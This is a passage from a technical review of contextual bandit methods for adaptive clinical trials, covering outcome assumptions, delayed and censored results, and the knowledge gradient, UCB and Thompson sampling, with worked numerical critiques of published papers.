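Each $w$ is an unknown weight, and each $\xi$ is a label the trial's designers set in advance. They set it to 1 if the term might affect the outcome and to 0 if they know it does not. For a purely prognostic attribute $l$, they keep the shared weight $w_{0l}$ and drop $w_{al}$ for every treatment $a$. For an attribute that affects only the response to treatment 3, they keep $w_{3l}$ and drop the attribute's other weights.

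The simulated trial has eight treatments, one attribute with four categories and one numerical attribute. If every treatment could respond differently to both attributes, the model would need four constants and a slope for each treatment, or 40 weights in all. With the labels, it needs 10. The trial gives each patient the treatment whose result is expected to improve the final treatment rule most. In two case studies motivated by sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, the *Management Science* paper reports that allocation rules of this kind can make such a trial significantly more efficient.

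Better prior knowledge may account for only a small part of such gains. In the simulations in *Expected Value of Information Methods for Contextual Ranking and Selection* (2021), by the same researchers, replacing random allocation with this look-ahead rule helped much more than using a prior that correctly described how outcomes were related across treatments and patient types. A correct prior helped when the trial was small. That study did not use labels to switch off weights, so the comparison is indirect.

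If the designers wrongly label age as purely prognostic in the two-group example, the model becomes additive again, and no amount of data will reveal the mistake. When doctors don't know enough to label the attributes, Alban and colleagues use LASSO to infer which terms matter. Another option would be a prior that puts doubtful interactions close to zero but leaves enough uncertainty for strong evidence to change the estimates.

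### Testing whether personalising helps at all

Personalising treatment may gain too little to be worth the extra weights. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, propose a way to check this with existing data. They estimate

$$\psi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}E[\mu(\pi(X),X)]-\max_aE[\mu(a,X)],$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of treatment rules under consideration. If that set includes every possible rule, $\psi$ is the average gain per patient from the best rule over the best single treatment, the same quantity that separated the two kinds of regret earlier.

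The obvious method is to find the best-looking rule and then see how well it does on the same patients. This exaggerates the benefit, because a rule can look best partly through luck. Li and Brunskill keep the two steps apart:

1. Shuffle the patients and divide them into six parts.
2. Use three parts to find the best-looking rule and the best-looking single treatment.
3. Use other parts to fit a model that predicts outcomes, and to estimate each patient's probability of getting each treatment.
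4. On a part not yet used, estimate how much better the rule does than the single treatment, using the actual outcomes to correct the predictions.
5. Repeat with the parts in different roles and with new shuffles, and combine the estimates.

The outcome model can include every prognostic attribute even if the treatment rule uses only a few.

One of the datasets comes from a trial in which patients with chronic depression received the drug nefazodone, psychotherapy or both. The test found no significant benefit from personalising treatment. This agrees with an earlier analysis of 647 patients and 50 attributes, in which the individualised rule recommended both treatments for every patient. With a simpler method that splits the data only once, 8% of random splits would have shown a significant benefit.

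The test also found no significant benefit in data on 199,517 people taking online courses. It found one for a job-training programme only after Li and Brunskill altered the earnings of participants aged 18 and 19 to create a benefit. The estimated gain was about \$10 a week, with a standard error of \$2.77. (They call the \$2.77 a confidence interval, but it must be one standard error, because dividing the gain by it gives exactly their test statistic of 3.645. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide.) Among the datasets with unaltered outcomes, the only significant benefit was 0.13 points out of 5, for recommending jokes.

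A negative result applies only to the kinds of rule the researchers tried, so another form of personalising might still help. The mathematical guarantees also assume that one treatment is better on average than all the others. In the two-group example, opposite effects in the two groups cancel out, leaving A and B tied at 60%. The guarantees therefore do not apply, even though choosing by age would raise the success rate by 20 points. Li and Brunskill leave such ties to future work.

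## What does the model assume about outcomes?

A contextual bandit can predict different best treatments for different patients if it includes the right attributes and interaction terms. Its predictions also depend on assumptions about outcomes, and the classical model shares most of them. The table compares Lai and Robbins's 1985 model with Wang and Powell's.

| | Context-free bandit | Contextual bandit | Medical case in which it fails |
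|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of outcome | One of several known types | Success or failure | Walking distance after surgery (contextual model only) |
| What the outcome depends on | Treatment | Treatment and context, through the link function | An untested gene matters, and carriers become more common |
| Mix of patients | Stable | Can change | More smokers join later (context-free model only) |
| Independence | Outcomes are independent | Outcomes are independent, given context and treatment | One person has both knees replaced and counts as two patients |
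| What the doctor sees | Outcome of the treatment given, before the next patient arrives | Same | A blood test six months later |
| Stability | Each treatment's success rate is constant | The success rate for each context and treatment is constant | Surgeons are still learning a new operation |
| Effect on other patients | None | None | A vaccine also protects the neighbours |
| Decisions per patient | One | One | A second antidepressant after the first fails |

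The restriction to success or failure is Wang and Powell's choice. Other contextual bandits, such as LinUCB, can use measured outcomes.

As in the classical model, a success rate can be an average over patients who differ in unrecorded ways, such as in an untested gene. This works only if the share of carriers stays the same and the choice of treatment does not depend on the gene.

Dependence between outcomes makes the doctor overconfident. If the outcomes of one person's two knee replacements have a correlation of 0.5, the doctor counts them as two independent outcomes when updating, but together they give only as much information about an average success rate as 1.33 independent outcomes.

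In the knee study, one patient's treatment could affect other patients if a bandit sent most of them to the best surgeon, who would get busier and whose results might get worse. The doctor could add workload to the context, but treatment choices would then affect later contexts, an effect that Wang and Powell's model does not include.

### Changing patients and changing treatments

Wang and Powell do not model which patients will arrive next, so contexts can come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The order still affects how fast the doctor learns, since treating a hundred patients under 65 teaches the doctor nothing about how older patients differ. The logarithmic regret bounds described earlier rely on varied patients arriving at random, and Wang and Powell prove no such bound for arbitrary orders.

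*Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2017) gives a real example of a patient mix that changed during a trial. BATTLE, a lung cancer trial, recruited patients from 2006 to 2009, and more smokers joined towards the end. Suppose every treatment works in 60% of non-smokers and 30% of smokers. If the share of smokers rises from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate falls from 54% to 42%, although no treatment has become worse. A context-free bandit that gave A mostly to early patients and B mostly to late ones would underestimate B's success rate relative to A's. A contextual bandit with a weight for smoking can attribute the difference to smoking.

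A contextual bandit has no such protection when the treatment itself changes. Villar and colleagues give the example of a new surgical technique that takes surgeons a long time to master. In Wang and Powell's model, the precision of a weight never falls, so old results count as much as new ones. If a surgeon succeeds with 80% of the first 100 patients and 50% of the next 100, the model ends up predicting a success rate close to 65%.

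One way to handle trends over time is to add time to the formula. A single time feature can correct for a trend that affects all treatments equally, but if only one treatment is improving, that treatment needs its own time feature. Either way, the doctor must guess the shape of the trend and estimate more weights. Another way is to discount old results. If each new patient reduces the influence of all earlier ones by 1%, the estimate adapts, but it never uses more than about 100 patients' worth of data. Robertson and colleagues report that many people see time trends as a major barrier to adaptive randomisation, mainly because of how the trends affect the final statistical test.

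### A knee replacement that costs less than $4,937.23

Wang and Powell count a knee replacement as a success if the cost of care after the operation is below \$4,937.23. Costs in their 212 cases ranged from \$1,787.69 to \$11,571.44. They set the threshold at the two-thirds quantile, so the most expensive third, about 71 cases, count as failures. If every cost were halved, the same method would halve the threshold, and a third of the cases would still count as failures.

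The measure also leaves out health, so a patient who gives up rehabilitation early and can hardly walk may count as a success, while one who recovers fully after expensive rehabilitation may count as a failure. Wang and Powell were responding to a US government programme that could make hospitals repay part of the cost of a knee replacement, depending on both cost and quality, but their outcome covers only cost. The same model would work with a measure of recovery.

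### What a cut-off loses

A cost of \$4,938 counts as a failure, just as one of \$11,571 does. Suppose physician P's patients cost \$4,900 (a success) in 70% of cases and \$11,000 (a failure) in the rest, while physician Q's cost \$2,000 (a success) in 60% of cases and \$5,000 (a failure) in the rest. A bandit that maximises successes would learn to choose P, even though P's patients cost \$6,730 on average and Q's cost \$3,200.

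A cut-off also slows learning. Suppose costs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and a physician lowers the mean by a small amount $d$. The share of patients below the threshold then rises by about $f(z)\,d/s$, where $f$ is the standard normal density and $z$ is the threshold's distance from the mean in standard deviations. If a share $p$ of patients succeeds, a success-or-failure outcome carries a fraction

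$$\frac{f(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

of the information in the cost itself. This is 64% for a cut at the median, 59% at the two-thirds quantile and 34% at the 90th percentile. By this measure, 212 successes and failures are worth about as much as 126 actual costs.

Williamson and Villar (2019), in *A response‐adaptive randomization procedure for multi‐armed clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes*, simulated cancer trials with several treatments and found that using the continuous outcome improved both efficiency and patient benefit. They explain that researchers still classify outcomes as success or failure because deaths and complete responses fit those categories but have no obvious value on a continuous scale. They filled in these missing values during the simulated trials, and the gains persisted when few were missing.

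A threshold can also be easier to interpret. *Making core outcomes more clinically meaningful* (Peacock, Lo and Sauzet, 2015) points out that doctors may care more about how many patients have dangerously poor lung function than about the average. But it warns that splitting the data at a threshold from the outset requires a larger sample and may distort the true difference.

A doctor can estimate both the cost and the chance that it stays below the threshold by modelling the cost and calculating the chance from that model. If costs are normally distributed with the same spread for all patients, this gives exactly the probit link, which Wang and Powell also allow as an alternative to the logistic function. This approach requires a stronger assumption about the shape of the cost distribution.

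### Outcomes that arrive late

In the knee study, nobody knows the total cost until rehabilitation ends, and new patients arrive in the meantime. A bandit can still choose treatments for them, but only with older information.

*Covariate Adjusted Response Adaptive Design with Delayed Outcomes* (Ma, Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a trial in Tanzania that tested whether cash payments help people with HIV stay in care. The investigators enrolled 530 people between 24 April and 14 December 2018 and planned to measure each person's viral load after six months. If people joined at a steady rate, about 415 had joined when the first result was due, so a bandit could have used results to choose treatments for only the last 115 or so.

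Many tests were also late because people missed appointments. More results came in within 100 days of the due date from people who received cash than from those who did not. Among cash recipients, more results came in on time from women than from men.

Ma and colleagues propose to estimate these delays during the trial and plan around them. The information about treatment $a$ in patients with context $x$ depends on

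$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\,e_t(a\mid x)\,\rho(T-t\mid x,a),$$

where $r_t$ is the share of patients who join in stage $t$, $e_t$ is the probability of giving them treatment $a$, and $\rho$ is the probability that the result arrives before the trial ends. A patient who joins late and gets a treatment with slow results adds little. It can therefore make sense to give that treatment more often in the early stages, whereas the classical allocation formulas use the same probabilities throughout.

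The method assumes that the delay is independent of the outcome among patients with the same context and treatment, and that the pattern of delays stays the same over time. The first assumption is doubtful in the HIV trial because people who miss appointments may also miss doses, which would make the early results look too good.

For context-free designs, *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) proves that delays do not change the large-sample results if the delays are independent of outcomes and have a finite average. This proof gives little reassurance about a trial like the Tanzanian one, where most people joined before the first outcome was due.

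### Outcomes that never arrive

If a patient drops out, the simplest response is to ignore the missing outcome. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, simulated how this affects different context-free rules. One example has 200 patients and two treatments that each work in 90% of patients, with half the outcomes on one treatment missing at random.

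A UCB rule gave about 66% of patients the treatment with missing outcomes. Its bonus depends on the number of outcomes seen, so with equal success rates the rule tends to equalise the number of *observed* outcomes. A treatment that loses half its outcomes then needs twice as many patients, or two thirds of the total. A greedy rule did the opposite and gave 63% of patients the treatment with complete outcomes. Its estimates start at 50%, and the treatment whose successes all get counted pulls ahead sooner. (The paper's label for these two figures puts the missing outcomes on the other treatment, which contradicts its own explanation.)

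Missing outcomes can cancel the benefit of adaptive allocation. When the treatments worked in 10% and 20% of patients and half the outcomes on the worse treatment were missing, UCB gave the better treatment to only about half the patients, as equal randomisation would. When the success rates were 80% and 90% and many outcomes on the better treatment were missing, the greedy rule gave that treatment to fewer than half the patients. Thompson sampling was only slightly affected.

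Chen and colleagues then replaced each missing outcome with a random success or failure, drawn using the treatment's observed success rate so far. This largely fixed UCB but not the greedy rule, which can settle on a treatment after a few early results, real or invented. It made the Gittins index perform worse. With success rates of 80% and 90% and half the outcomes missing, the share of patients on the better treatment fell from about 90% to 80%. Treating invented outcomes as real also overstates how much evidence the doctor has.

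*Group Efficient Randomized-Adaptive Designs with Delayed and Missing Responses* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) estimates success rates from the observed outcomes alone and updates the odds of assigning each treatment weekly, fortnightly or monthly. If a share $\beta$ of a treatment's outcomes is missing, the variance of its estimated success rate grows by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$, so losing 20% of outcomes raises the variance by 25%. The proofs require that a missing outcome is no more likely to be a failure than an observed one.

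A contextual model can relax this condition. If older patients drop out more often and do worse, ignoring the missing outcomes makes a treatment's overall success rate look too high. A belief model that includes age avoids this error, as long as dropout doesn't depend on outcome among patients of the same age on the same treatment. No method here works if patients leave because the treatment is failing and nothing in the records shows it.

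### Survival times

In cancer trials the outcome is often how long a patient lives. Many patients have left the trial or recently joined it, so the doctor knows only that they were alive when last seen. Statisticians call such survival times *censored*.

Suppose ten patients get a treatment. One dies in the first year, four leave the trial alive after two years, one dies in the third year, and four live for at least five years. The estimate of five-year survival depends on what the doctor does with the four who left:

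| How the doctor counts the four who left | Estimated five-year survival |
|---|---|
| As deaths | 40% |
| Not at all | 67% |
| As five-year survivors | 80% |
| As survivors for two years, then not at all (Kaplan–Meier) | 72% |

The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* multiplies the survival rates at each death. Nine of ten patients were still alive after the first death, and four of the five still being followed were alive after the second, so the estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Leaving out the four patients whose follow-up ended between the two deaths would discard the fact that they survived two years. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) warns that treating the last time a patient was seen as the time of death systematically underestimates survival.

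*Variance-Adaptive Upper Confidence Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Kaplan–Meier Survival Estimation* (Cui and Papanicolaou, 2026) combines the Kaplan–Meier estimator with a UCB rule. The rule's exploration bonus depends on the estimated variance of the survival rate as well as the number of patients. The paper's simulation had 1,000 patients and three treatments with five-year survival of about 55%, 47% and 45%. The rule gave 64% of patients the best treatment, compared with 44% for a UCB rule that discarded censored patients and 33% for equal randomisation.

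Part of this gain seems to come from exploring less, not from handling censoring better. A mostly greedy rule that also discarded censored patients reached 53%, and an older UCB rule that used Kaplan–Meier with a larger exploration bonus reached 52%. Exploring less risks abandoning the best treatment. In 9 of 100 longer simulations, the new rule never returned to the best treatment after its first six patients. Cui and Papanicolaou added a check that reconsiders neglected treatments, and it brought the best treatment back in all nine.

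The assumption that censoring is independent of survival fails if patients leave because they are getting sicker. *Adaptive Experimentation for Censored Survival Outcomes* (2026) requires independence only among patients with the same attributes and treatment, which is more plausible when the attributes include how sick the patient is. *Off-Policy Evaluation* corrects for censoring by weighting the patients who remain. If half of the patients of a certain kind have left by some point, each one who remains counts twice. When few remain, the weights become large and the estimates unreliable.

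Xu, Lu and Song (2026), in *Online Survival Analysis*, built a contextual bandit for survival times. It uses the Cox model, in which a patient's risk of dying at time $s$ is

$$\lambda_0(s)\,e^{x^\top\beta}.$$

Here $\lambda_0(s)$ is a baseline risk shared by all patients, $x$ contains the features of the patient and the treatment, and $\beta$ contains the weights. The best treatment is the one with the lowest $x^\top\beta$, so the doctor can choose it without knowing the baseline. If a patient joined 14 months ago and is still alive, the model can already use those 14 months of information. Waiting for complete outcomes would bias the estimates, because patients who die early have complete outcomes sooner.

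Xu and colleagues require patients to vary enough and deaths to accumulate, but they do not require contexts to arrive at random. The regret bound grows roughly like $\sqrt T$ if deaths grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. In American breast cancer records, deaths grew more like $T^{0.7}$, which weakens the bound to about $T^{0.65}$. The Cox model also assumes that each treatment multiplies the risk by the same factor at all times. An operation that is dangerous in the first month but protective for years afterwards breaks this assumption.

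### Harms as well as benefits

A single success-or-failure outcome doesn't capture side effects unless its definition includes them. Suppose drug A helps 70% of patients and seriously harms 30%, while drug B helps 60% and harms 10%. A bandit that counts only benefits will favour A.

The doctor could instead maximise the benefit rate minus $c$ times the harm rate, where $c$ is how bad a serious harm is compared with losing the benefit. If $c$ is 0.5, both drugs score 0.55. A is better for any smaller value, and B for any larger one. Trial data can't determine $c$, and patients may disagree about it. The doctor must learn a second set of weights to predict harms. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) addresses this problem for early trials, when doctors know least about a drug's dangers.

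Another approach avoids choosing $c$ by ranking the outcomes by importance. To compare two treatments, the doctor takes a patient from each and checks who did better on the most important outcome, such as survival. If they tie, the doctor compares them on the next outcome, such as a side effect. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization* uses these comparisons to adapt the odds of assigning each treatment. But ranking is also a value judgement, because a small difference in the first outcome can outweigh a large one in the second.

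### When one patient needs several decisions

Wang and Powell model one decision per patient. In a long illness, the first treatment affects which later treatments will work, so a bandit that uses only the first result can choose badly.

A one-decision bandit that counts only the first response can choose a starting treatment that helps fewer patients overall. Suppose antidepressant A helps 60% of patients, and the best follow-up drug helps 20% of the rest. Antidepressant B helps 50%, and the best follow-up drug helps 50% of the rest. The bandit would choose A, but starting with A eventually helps 60% + 40% × 20% = 68% of patients, while starting with B helps 50% + 50% × 50% = 75%.

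A *dynamic treatment regime* is a set of rules, one for each stage, for choosing the next treatment based on the patient's whole history. If the doctor knows the outcome probabilities, they can find the best regime by working backwards. They first find the best follow-up for each possible history, then choose the first treatment assuming the best follow-up will come next.

The same backward reasoning applies to experiments. Zhang and van der Laan (2026), in *Longitudinal Adaptive Experimental Design for Learning Multiple Target Estimands*, show that the best probabilities for assigning early treatments depend on those planned for later ones. Their ideal design is meant to make estimates precise rather than to maximise successes among the patients in the trial. At the last stage, it assigns each treatment with probability proportional to the remaining uncertainty about it, measured as a standard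 deviation. For earlier stages, they work backwards, adding the uncertainty that each choice leaves for later. They also find that a design tuned to one stage can make estimates for another stage much less precise.

Adding stages leaves fewer patients in each combination of treatments and responses. With two treatments at each of two stages and a yes-or-no response in between, there are eight combinations of first treatment, response and second treatment. A trial of 200 patients would have an average of 25 in each, before the doctor considers any other patient attribute.

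Even knee replacement may involve two decisions, the choice of surgeon and the choice of rehabilitation facility. Wang and Powell's formula allows the doctor to make both together, before the operation. A doctor who waited could use the result of the operation to choose the facility, but would then need a dynamic treatment regime.

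## How is the next patient's treatment chosen?

In principle, a doctor can find the best way to run a bandit by working backwards from the last patient to the first, much as they would work backwards to find the best dynamic treatment regime. With two treatments and 100 patients who are all alike, they would have to solve about 4.4 million small problems, one for each possible record of successes and failures. A computer can do this easily, but with 20 treatments there are more than 10³⁴ possible records after 100 patients.

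The contextual problem is even harder. Wang and Powell's model has 52 weights, each with a mean and a precision, so a state of belief consists of 104 numbers. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁰⁴ possible states. The Gittins index avoids this problem by scoring each treatment separately, but it is no longer optimal when a result on one treatment changes beliefs about another, or when the number of patients is finite. Doctors therefore have to rely on approximate rules.

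### Before and after the next patient arrives

Wang and Powell start from the exact equations and then approximate them. Let $K_n$ be the doctor's beliefs after $n$ results, let $x$ be the context of the patient now waiting, and let $Y$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The expected number of successes from this patient onwards, under the best strategy, is

$$V_n(K_n,x)=\max_a E\left[Y+W_{n+1}(K_{n+1})\right].$$

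$W_{n+1}$ is the value of the updated beliefs at a moment when nobody knows who the next patient will be. It averages over the possible contexts $x'$ of that patient:

$$W_{n+1}(K_{n+1})=E_{x'}\left[V_{n+1}(K_{n+1},x')\right].$$

Suppose only one more patient will come, and that patient is equally likely to be under or over 65. If the best treatment for each age group has a predicted success rate of 80% for younger patients and 60% for older ones, the doctor's current beliefs give an expected 0.70 successes for the next patient. If the current patient's result raises the predicted rate for older patients to 70%, the expected number rises to 0.75.

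This split lets the doctor estimate the value of beliefs by averaging over patients in existing records, without a probability model of all their attributes. To compute the average in the second equation, the doctor must still assume something about who is likely to come next, and past patients are the obvious basis for that assumption.

### Looking one result ahead

The *knowledge gradient* is how much one more result is expected to improve the next decision. A doctor who uses it chooses a treatment as if the current patient's result were the last one they could learn from, and every later patient would get the treatment that looks best after that result.

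Suppose the doctor knows that treatment A works in 60% of patients and has a uniform prior for treatment B. If B succeeds in the current patient, its estimated success rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and later patients should get B. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/3, and they should get A. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so the knowledge gradient of B is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23+\tfrac12\times0.6-0.6=0.033.$$

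Giving the current patient B instead of A lowers their estimated chance of success from 60% to 50%. B is worth trying if more than three future patients stand to benefit.

Now suppose A works in 70% of patients. One success with B would raise B's estimated success rate only to 67%, so the doctor would give A to the next patient whatever the result of trying B. The knowledge gradient is therefore zero, and the doctor never tries B, even with a million patients to come. But there is a 30% chance that B is better than A. If the doctor could learn B's true success rate, the expected success rate for later patients would rise from 70% to 74.5%.

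A doctor who looked two results ahead could do better. They would try B once, return to A after a failure, and try B again after a success. Two successes would raise B's estimate to 75%, and the doctor would then keep giving B. If more than 13 patients follow the first two, this plan produces more successes on average than always giving A.

The table shows how much a batch of trials of B would raise the expected success rate of the next decision.

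| Trials of B | A works in 60% | A works in 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| Unlimited | 0.080 | 0.045 |

In the last column, the second trial is worth more than the first. In their textbook *Optimal Learning*, Powell and Ryzhov (2018) call this pattern an S-curve because the value of information starts almost flat, then climbs, then levels off. When A works in 60% of patients, the first trial of B is worth more than any later one, so their claim that an S-curve always arises when outcomes are successes or failures is too strong.

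Powell and Ryzhov's remedy, KG(*), credits a treatment with the highest average value per trial that any batch size can achieve. In the 70% example, batches of two and three both achieve the highest average, 0.0083 per trial, so the doctor would try B if more than 24 future patients could benefit. KG(*) assumes that there are enough patients to complete the batch.

Trying every treatment a little can also be wasteful. Frazier and Powell show in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* that when many options look identical, it is often better to ignore some completely. Powell and Ryzhov give the example of dividing 50 tests among 50 options. Testing every option once is best when the tests are precise, but in their noisiest case it is better to pick eight options arbitrarily and test only those. A hospital with 20 physicians and about 200 patients may face a similar choice.

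*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decision Making for Expensive Cost Functions* proves that a knowledge-gradient rule eventually finds the best option, but only when outcomes during the trial don't count. In that setting, the doctor chooses by the value of information alone and breaks ties at random. In the 70% example, the values for A and B are both zero, so B gets tested. When current patients count too, A wins every tie because its predicted success rate is higher. Wang and Powell write that the knowledge gradient "correctly captures the full value of information", but this example shows that it can be zero even when the information has value.

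### Choosing a treatment that is worse in every way

*On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) describes a second problem. Suppose treatments A and B start with uniform priors, then A fails in both of its patients and B fails in all three of its own. A's estimated success rate is now 1/4 and B's is 1/5. The doctor also knows less about A, so A is the better choice both for the current patient and for learning.

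The knowledge gradient can still favour B. Another failure on A would only lower its estimate to 1/5, level with B, so no single result on A would give the doctor a reason to switch, and A's knowledge gradient is zero. A success on B, which has a probability of 1/5, would raise its estimate to 1/3, above A's. B's knowledge gradient is therefore 1/5 × (1/3 − 1/4), or about 0.017 per future patient. With more than three future patients, the total gain exceeds the 0.05 reduction in the current patient's estimated chance of success, and the rule chooses B.

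Edwards and colleagues found that such mistakes are most common when all treatments have low success rates. They should matter less in the knee data, where two thirds of cases count as successes. One of their remedies is to forbid such choices. Another is an index that compares each treatment with an imaginary one whose success rate is known. This index avoids the mistake but takes only the next result into account. Its value for an untried treatment with a uniform prior never exceeds 2/3, so a doctor using it would still never try B when A works in 70% of patients.

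### Adding the patient's context

In the contextual version, the doctor gives the current patient the treatment with the highest value of

$$p(a,x\mid K)+\tau\,\nu(a,x).$$

The first term is the predicted success rate of treatment $a$ for a patient with context $x$, given the beliefs $K$. The second is the planning weight $\tau$ times the knowledge gradient,

$$\nu(a,x)=E\left[W(K^{+})\right]-W(K),\qquad W(K)=E_{x'}\left[\max_{a'}p(a',x'\mid K)\right],$$

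where $K^{+}$ stands for the beliefs after the current patient's result.

Wang and Powell say only that $\tau$ reflects a planning horizon. In Edwards and colleagues' version, $\tau$ is the number of patients who come after the current one. If patients keep coming forever but each counts 1% less than the one before, $\tau$ is 99. When results arrive late, $\tau$ should leave out patients the doctor treats before the result is known. *Learning Personalized Treatment Strategies with Predictive and Prognostic Covariates* extends the knowledge gradient to trials with such delays.

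For each patient, the doctor's computer does the following:

1. Predict the patient's chance of success on each treatment.
2. For each treatment, update the beliefs twice, once as if it had succeeded and once as if it had failed.
3. Under each set of updated beliefs, find the best predicted success rate for a future patient.
4. Average the two results, weighting them by the predicted chances of success and failure, and subtract the best rate under the current beliefs.
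5. Multiply by $\tau$, add the current patient's predicted success rate, and choose the treatment with the highest total.

Wang and Powell's definition of the knowledge gradient averages over future patients in step 3, but their printed calculation uses the current patient's context $x$ throughout, as if every future patient had the same attributes.

Suppose half the patients are under 65. Treatment A works in 70% of younger patients and 60% of older ones. Treatment B's success rate is unknown but the same in both groups, with a uniform prior.

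| Current patient | Cost of trying B | Value as printed | Value as defined | Future patients needed, as printed | Future patients needed, as defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.017 | Never worth trying | More than 12 |
| 65 and over | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.017 | More than 3 | More than 6 |

One success on B would change the treatment of older patients but not of younger ones. The printed calculation therefore leaves out the benefit that a younger patient's result could have for older patients. It also doubles the value of an older patient's result, because it counts every later patient as older. The error could be much larger for a rare kind of patient.

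Computing the correct average is a small job for a computer. With 20 physicians, the printed calculation needs 800 predictions for step 3 (20 choices now × 2 outcomes × 20 choices later). Averaging over 200 past patients raises this to 160,000.

Errors in the predictions themselves may be a bigger problem, because $\tau$ multiplies them. Suppose the doctor knows that B works in exactly 50% of patients, while A's success rate depends on a single weight with mean 1 and variance 1. Under Wang and Powell's approximations, A's predicted success rate is 70.0%, rising to 74.3% after a success and falling to 58.7% after a failure. A stays ahead of B either way, so another result on A has no value for the next decision.

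If the probabilities were exact, the average of the two updated predictions would equal the original 70.0%. The approximations lower it to 69.6%, so A's computed knowledge gradient is −0.004 instead of zero. If $\tau$ is above about 51, this error makes the rule choose B, even though B is worse for the current patient and the doctor learns nothing from it. Computing the probabilities by numerical integration would take longer but largely avoid the problem.

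### Does posterior reshaping value several trials at once?

Wang and Powell recognise that a single success or failure may have almost no value on its own, so they use *posterior reshaping*. Before calculating the knowledge gradient, they multiply the variances of the weights by $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is a number the designers choose. The actual belief updates stay the same. Wang and Powell compare reshaping with KG(*) and suggest thinking of it as hypothetically repeating each trial.

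The comparison fails when $\eta$ is below 1. In the example where A works in 60% of patients, setting $\eta=0.5$ halves the standard deviation of the belief about B, which corresponds to a beta prior with parameters 5.5 and 5.5 and the same mean. One success then raises B's estimate only to 54%, still below A's 60%, so the knowledge gradient falls from 0.033 to zero. With the original prior, two trials of B at once would raise the value of the information from 0.033 to 0.050.

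A formula that Powell and Ryzhov give for normally distributed outcomes explains why. If the belief about a treatment has variance $v$ and each outcome has variance $s^2$, the average of $m$ outcomes will shift the estimate by an amount with variance

$$\frac{v^2}{v+s^2/m}.$$

A larger shift is more likely to change the decision. When $v$ and $s^2$ are both 1, the variance of the shift is 0.5 for one imagined patient and 0.8 for four, because imagining more patients makes the outcome more precise. Setting $\eta=0.5$ shrinks $v$, which makes the doctor more certain before seeing the outcome, and the variance for one patient falls to 0.05.

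KG(*) never gives a trial less value than the ordinary knowledge gradient does, because the batch sizes it compares include one. Shrinking the variance usually lowers a trial's value, and in the limit of $\eta=0$ the doctor always chooses the treatment with the highest predicted success rate. Wang and Powell say that a smaller $\eta$ favours exploitation. $\eta=0.5$ did best in their simulations, so any benefit probably came from exploring less, not from valuing several trials at once. An $\eta$ above 1 would increase the value of a trial, as a batch does.

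### Contextual UCB and Thompson sampling

A doctor can use the same logistic belief model without calculating the value of information. For a given patient and treatment, the sum inside the link function has a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $s_a$. A contextual UCB rule works as follows:

1. Calculate $\mu_a$ and $s_a$ for each treatment, using the current patient's context.
2. Add a bonus to get $\mu_a+\alpha s_a$, where the designers choose $\alpha$.
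3. Give the treatment with the highest total, then update the beliefs with the result.

The link function is always increasing, so the totals can be compared without converting them into success rates. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decision Making* uses a rule of this kind with $\alpha=1$. Unlike Lai's context-free index, this rule does not depend on how many patients remain.

Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw:

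1. Draw a value for every weight from its current normal distribution.
2. Pretend that these values are correct and calculate each treatment's success rate for the current patient.
3. Give the treatment with the highest rate, then update the beliefs with the result.

Each treatment's chance of being chosen therefore equals the current probability that it is best for this patient, as in Thompson's original rule.

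In the earlier example, treatment A's weight had mean 0.2 and variance 0.05, and B's had mean 0 and variance 1. For a patient whose own part of the sum is zero, A has the higher predicted success rate, 55% against 50%. UCB with $\alpha=1$ chooses B, whose total is 1 against 0.42 for A. Thompson sampling chooses B with probability 42%. The knowledge gradient chooses B if at least three more patients will follow.

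UCB's choice can also depend on uncertainty unrelated to the treatments. Suppose this patient has several rare conditions, so that the patient's part of the sum has a variance of 9. This uncertainty affects both treatments equally, but the standard deviations are now $\sqrt{9.05}$ for A and $\sqrt{10}$ for B, so the difference between their bonuses shrinks from 0.78 to 0.15 and UCB chooses A. The patient's part cancels when Thompson sampling compares the treatments, so B's probability of being chosen stays at 42%.

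### Which rule suits a small trial?

| | Contextual UCB | Thompson sampling | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice for the same patient and beliefs | Always the same | Random | Always the same, except for ties |
| Main work per patient with 20 physicians | 20 totals | One draw of all weights, then 20 sums | 40 trial updates, then 800 to 160,000 predictions |
| Allows for the number of patients left | No | No | Yes, through $\tau$ |
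| Settings to choose | $\alpha$ | None in the basic version | $\tau$, and $\eta$ with reshaping |
| Main risk in a small trial | Too much exploration | Too much exploration | Never trying a treatment that needs several successes to catch up |

Computing time matters less in medicine than online. Powell and Ryzhov note that a website may have 50 milliseconds to choose, whereas people making expensive decisions can wait seconds or minutes. But the computation needed for the knowledge gradient grows quickly if the doctor chooses combinations of treatments. With 20 physicians and the 58 groups of caregivers in Wang and Powell's data, each patient requires 2,320 trial updates to cover 1,160 pairs.

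The number of remaining patients matters most near the end of a trial. For the last patient, $\tau$ is zero, so the knowledge-gradient rule gives the treatment with the highest predicted success rate, which is A in the example above. UCB still chooses B, and Thompson sampling still gives B with probability 42%, although no later patient can benefit from what is learned.

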